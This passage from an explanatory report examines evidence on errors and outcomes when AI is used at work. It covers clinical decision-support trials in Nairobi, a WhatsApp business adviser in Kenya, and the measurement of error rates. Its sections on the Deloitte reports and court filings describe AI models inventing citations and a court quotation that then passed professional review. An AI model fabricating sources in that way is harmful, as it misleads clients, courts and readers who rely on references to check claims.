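
METR's first trial, with 246 tasks, had a margin of error of about 18 percentage points on each side. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so reducing it to 7 points would take about 1,700 similar tasks. Even then, a trial that measured only total time could not distinguish a saving of 7% from one of 9%, the figures for slow adoption and doubled review time in the invented job. Recording drafting and checking time separately would reveal the difference with far fewer tasks, because doubling review time would add almost two hours to every deliverable.

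## Errors and outcomes where AI is in use

Studies of time and output don't show whether the work was right or what happened to the people who relied on it. An expert can judge one piece of work better than another and still be wrong about its consequences, such as whether a patient recovers or a court case is lost. Some of the best evidence on both errors and outcomes comes from clinics in Nairobi, where physicians rated the care clinicians gave with and without an AI assistant, and researchers asked the patients how they were.

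### A second opinion for clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around the city. Patients usually see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit, but the officer makes all the decisions. The tool shows a green mark if it finds no problem. A yellow mark means a moderate concern, and the officer can ignore it. A red alert means a possible danger to the patient, and the officer has to acknowledge it before continuing.

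*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits to 15 of the clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given the tool to half of the clinicians at each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians, who knew nothing about the tool, read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits and scored four parts of the care from 1 to 5, where a 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

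The table shows results for March and April, after clinicians had spent a month getting used to the tool. The error rates are calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

| Part of the visit | Errors without AI | Errors with AI | Relative reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% | 22% to 41% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 1% to 19% |
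| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% | 7% to 18% |

The physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But they didn't know who had used AI, so random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one.

A more serious problem is that the physicians judged the notes and never saw the patients. If a clinician asked about a symptom but didn't write down the answer, the physicians could have counted an error where the care was fine. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, about 600 characters against 490 by the end of the study, so some of the improvement may be in the record-keeping. Better record-keeping is less likely to explain other findings, such as fewer wrong diagnoses and inappropriate drugs.

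The tool also needed a lot of support from managers. In the first month, clinicians often left red alerts unresolved, and treatment errors fell by only about 4%, which could have been chance. Penda then coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the group that couldn't see the alerts.

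Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. If the tool made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 23% of the time. About 60% of the patients had no recorded outcome, which further weakens the comparison. Patients in the two groups were also about equally likely to come back unexpectedly or seek care elsewhere.

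### A trial that followed the patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial at Penda that followed patients much more closely. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. They phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days, and lost track of fewer than 1% of them.

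The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency or higher-level care, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted, without knowing who had used AI.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a 95% range from 45% lower to 8% higher.

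Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures with AI, but this is the adjusted figure, and the actual number of failures was slightly higher with AI. The two results probably differ because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the other group's. If treatment fails more often at clinics like that one, the raw comparison is biased against the AI.

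The family physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. The AI group's odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher, and its odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. But Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference between the groups in several specific practices, including the correct use of antibiotics and the diagnosis of high blood pressure. Patients in the AI group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics, while the AI cost four cents per patient.

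In UCSF's *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the physician Sumant Ranji says of the trial, "The process improved, but the outcome did not." That fairly describes what the trial detected, but the trial's range of uncertainty still includes a substantial benefit.

### Why better care may not show up in recovery rates

Most errors do no visible harm within two weeks. In the first study, physicians found a treatment error in 57% of visits without AI, but in the trial, treatment failed for only about 2% of patients. Even if treatment errors caused all of these failures, only about one error in 28 would have led to a failure.

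This limits how much the tool could have improved outcomes. Suppose AI prevents a share *a* of treatment errors, treatment errors cause a share *s* of failures, and the errors that AI prevents are no more harmful than the rest. Then

reduction in failures = a × s

In the first study, *a* was 12.7%. The table shows how many patients a trial would need to have an 80% chance of detecting the resulting difference, assuming a baseline failure rate of 2%. It makes the same allowance as Agweyu and colleagues for similarities between patients who see the same clinician.

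| Failures caused by treatment errors | Failure rate with AI | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.75% | 134,000 |
| Half | 1.87% | 550,000 |
| A quarter | 1.94% | 2.3 million |

The trial had fewer than 10,000 patients because its designers planned to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, which is close to the number in the most favourable row of the table.

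The benefit would be larger if the tool were especially good at catching dangerous errors, which is what Penda intended the red alerts to do. Penda reviewed the deaths of two patients in the first study, and the AI had raised red alerts about both. One patient's clinician was in the group that couldn't see the alerts. The other patient died early in the study, when alerts didn't always appear, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. Two cases are too few to show how many deaths the tool might prevent.

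Good advice also helps only if clinicians act on it. In the trial, the family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed only 20% of the alerts in full and 57% in part.

The two groups may also have been more alike than they appear. The trial began four days after the first study ended, and clinicians in that study had learned to avoid some of the mistakes that trigger red alerts. If some of them were in the trial's comparison group, they may have continued to avoid those mistakes.

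Two weeks may also be too short to reveal some missed diagnoses. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold until a yellow alert about his heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Without the alert, Njeri would have sent him home. If he had recovered from his cold and nobody had discovered the defect within 14 days, a trial would have recorded his treatment as a success.

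Patients' reports can make worse care look better. In the first study, 7.9% of patients whose clinician had prescribed an inappropriate drug sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate drugs. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were satisfied when they got the medicine they wanted, whether or not they needed it. A clinic that judged its staff by how many patients went elsewhere could therefore reward unnecessary prescriptions.

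GDPval's nursing tasks have the same limitation as the physicians' ratings. A grader can tell whether a care plan looks safe and complete, but the plan's effect on a patient depends on whether staff follow it and whether the illness would have passed anyway.

### The same advice with opposite results

Business owners can measure the effect of advice in sales and profits. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, whose businesses included poultry farms and fast-food shops. Half could ask a GPT-4 adviser questions over WhatsApp, and it answered each with three to five practical suggestions. The other half received an ordinary business guide. The researchers surveyed everyone about revenue and profits before and after.

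| Business before the trial | Effect of AI, in standard deviations | 95% range | Approximate change in revenue or profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | |
| Below the median | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | nearly 10% lower |
| Above the median | 0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | 15% higher |

The average effect was close to zero because the gains and losses largely cancelled out. The gain for the stronger businesses could be due to chance, but the difference in effect between the stronger and weaker halves probably isn't. The researchers planned this comparison in advance, so it is more credible than a pattern noticed afterwards.

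The 2024 paper suggested that weaker owners did worse because they asked for help with harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, instead finds that weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and received similar advice but acted on different parts of it. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, weaker owners more often followed generic suggestions to cut prices or buy advertising, which raised costs or reduced margins without bringing in enough customers. Stronger owners picked ideas that suited their business. For example, one car wash owner began selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

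If this explanation is right, no comparison of deliverables could have predicted the results, because both groups got much the same advice and graders would have given the adviser a similar win rate for each. The pattern is also the reverse of the one in customer support, where less experienced workers gained most. A support agent can send a good suggested reply unchanged, but a business owner has to decide which of five suggestions to try.

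The uneven effect may not be typical. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), which reports field experiments in online retail, found little evidence that AI's effect on sales depended on the seller's size or experience.

The more recent *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) found larger gains in an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups. All the firms received AI models and technical training, and a randomly chosen group also studied how other companies had reorganised their work around AI (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*). That group found 44% more uses for AI and completed 12% more tasks, but earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Most of the extra revenue went to the most successful firms, so a typical startup probably gained much less.

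Every firm had AI, so the experiment measured the value of knowing where to use it rather than the value of AI itself. The experiment also found 12% more tasks but 90% more revenue, which shows that a count of finished work can be a poor predictor of its value.

The results of these two trials may not hold for current models or for other kinds of business. *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* (Cirera, 2026) describes a trial that will measure sales and profits, with a final survey in 2027.

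### A government report with invented sources

In 2025, the Australian government published a 237-page report by the consulting firm Deloitte on the computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. The report cited academic papers that did not exist and included an invented quotation attributed to a federal court judgment, according to *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025).

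Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at Sydney University, spotted the problem as soon as he read a reference to a book by a colleague, Lisa Burton Crawford, because he had never heard of the book. Correspondence released by the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations shows that the reference had a plausible title, a publisher and page numbers, so a reader from another field would have had to look it up.

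The report was dated 4 July, and the first press article about its errors appeared on 22 August, according to a letter from the Australian Department of Finance. The report had therefore been treated as finished work for seven weeks. Deloitte then corrected the references and disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model through Microsoft's Azure service. Deloitte said the corrections didn't affect the report's findings or recommendations. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000, roughly 22% of a contract worth about A$440,000.

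*WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a similar, later case in Western Australia. The state had paid Deloitte A$166,000 for a study of the costs and benefits of merging three universities. Readers found references to sources that don't exist, and journalists then found wrong totals in an appendix, including one that listed two costs as adding up to A$399 million when the correct sum was A$659 million. The government has asked for a refund, although it had been told that the errors did not change the findings.

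The wrong total may not have come from AI. Deloitte had disclosed using AI to gather research, summarise information and proofread, but not to do the arithmetic, and people also make spreadsheet errors without AI. Invented references are much more typical of language models, which can produce a convincing fake title as easily as a real one.

In both cases, the client was told that the conclusions still held. This may be true, since a correct statement can have a false reference. But readers use references to check a report's claims, and they can't do that when the source doesn't exist. Even if every recommendation holds, someone has to find out which claims still have support.

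### Court filings and the missing denominator

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers filed a brief that cited nonexistent court decisions generated by ChatGPT. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Many similar cases have followed in other courts, and the researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of them.

A count of known cases is not an error rate. If lawyers file N documents with the help of AI, a share r of them contain an invented citation, and someone discovers and reports a share d of those, then

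known cases = N × r × d

The same count can come from very different error rates, as these invented figures show.

| AI-assisted filings | Share of faulty filings discovered | Known cases | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| 50,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 20% |

A rising count of known cases also does not necessarily mean that the error rate is rising. If twice as many lawyers use AI and judges become twice as likely to notice invented citations, the count will quadruple with no change in the error rate. It could rise even while the models improve.

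Known cases also overrepresent errors that are easy to prove. An opposing lawyer can search for a cited decision and show that it doesn't exist. Showing that a brief misstates a real decision takes much more work, and a judge may treat the misstatement as a weak argument rather than report it as an error. The known cases involving consulting reports have the same bias, because anyone can use a library catalogue to check whether a cited book exists.

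These cases show that invented sources can get past professionals responsible for checking them. They can't show whether AI-assisted documents contain more errors than other documents, or whether the errors are becoming more common.

### Poor work passed on to colleagues

Most bad deliverables never become public because a colleague deals with them first. In *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (2025), researchers from BetterUp Labs and Stanford University's Social Media Lab use "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks good but lacks the substance to move a task forward. Of the 1,150 full-time US employees they surveyed, about 40% said they had received workslop in the previous month. Those recipients estimated that each instance took nearly two hours to deal with.

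The survey highlights extra work for colleagues that studies of individual productivity can miss. If someone saves an hour by sending a careless AI draft and the recipient spends two hours repairing it, the sender appears more productive while the company loses an hour overall. The growth of code review in software firms is consistent with work shifting in the same way from authors to reviewers.

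The figures themselves are much weaker evidence. Recipients had to judge which documents were AI-generated, remember how often they had received them and estimate the time they had lost. The developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged AI's effect on their own speed, so an estimate of two hours could easily be wrong. People may also blame AI for any document that is long and vague. BetterUp sells coaching and other services to employers and has a commercial interest in showing that companies use AI badly.

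The survey also has no comparison group. Employees sent each other confusing reports before they had AI, and they would have spent some of the two hours fixing colleagues' drafts even without it, so only the extra rework can be attributed to AI.

### Error rates with AI and without it

To find the extra errors, researchers need to compare similar work by people with and without AI. Penda's clinicians made fewer errors with AI, while the Boston Consulting Group consultants recommended the wrong brand more often with it.

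AI Consult checked decisions that a clinician had already begun to make, so when it missed an error, the patient was often no worse off than without the tool. In the consulting experiment, participants could take their recommendation from GPT-4, and the researchers had chosen a problem on which its answer would be misleading. The comparison suggests that the error rate depends on how people use a model as well as on the model, but the tasks were too different to show how much use matters.

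More recent evidence comes from software, though it concerns rework, not errors directly. In the 2026 study of 718 firms, reviewers sent back a larger share of code changes when developers used agents. This may be because the code contained more faults, the changes were larger, or reviewers had become more suspicious. The firms also weren't randomly assigned to use agents.

A law or accounting firm could compare its error rates with and without AI by drawing random samples of both kinds of document. Specialists who didn't know which documents were produced with AI would check every citation and figure against its source, which could find errors that nobody had noticed or complained about. The firm would need to assign similar work to be done with and without AI, because otherwise people might use AI only on routine documents, which contain fewer errors anyway.

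The firm would also have to record how serious each error was. In a hypothetical example, 10% of reports written without AI contain an error that costs $1,000 to fix, an average of $100 per report. With AI, only 6% contain such an error, but another 0.5% contain one that costs $20,000 to fix. The share of reports with an error falls from 10% to 6.5%, but the average cost per report rises from $100 to $160.
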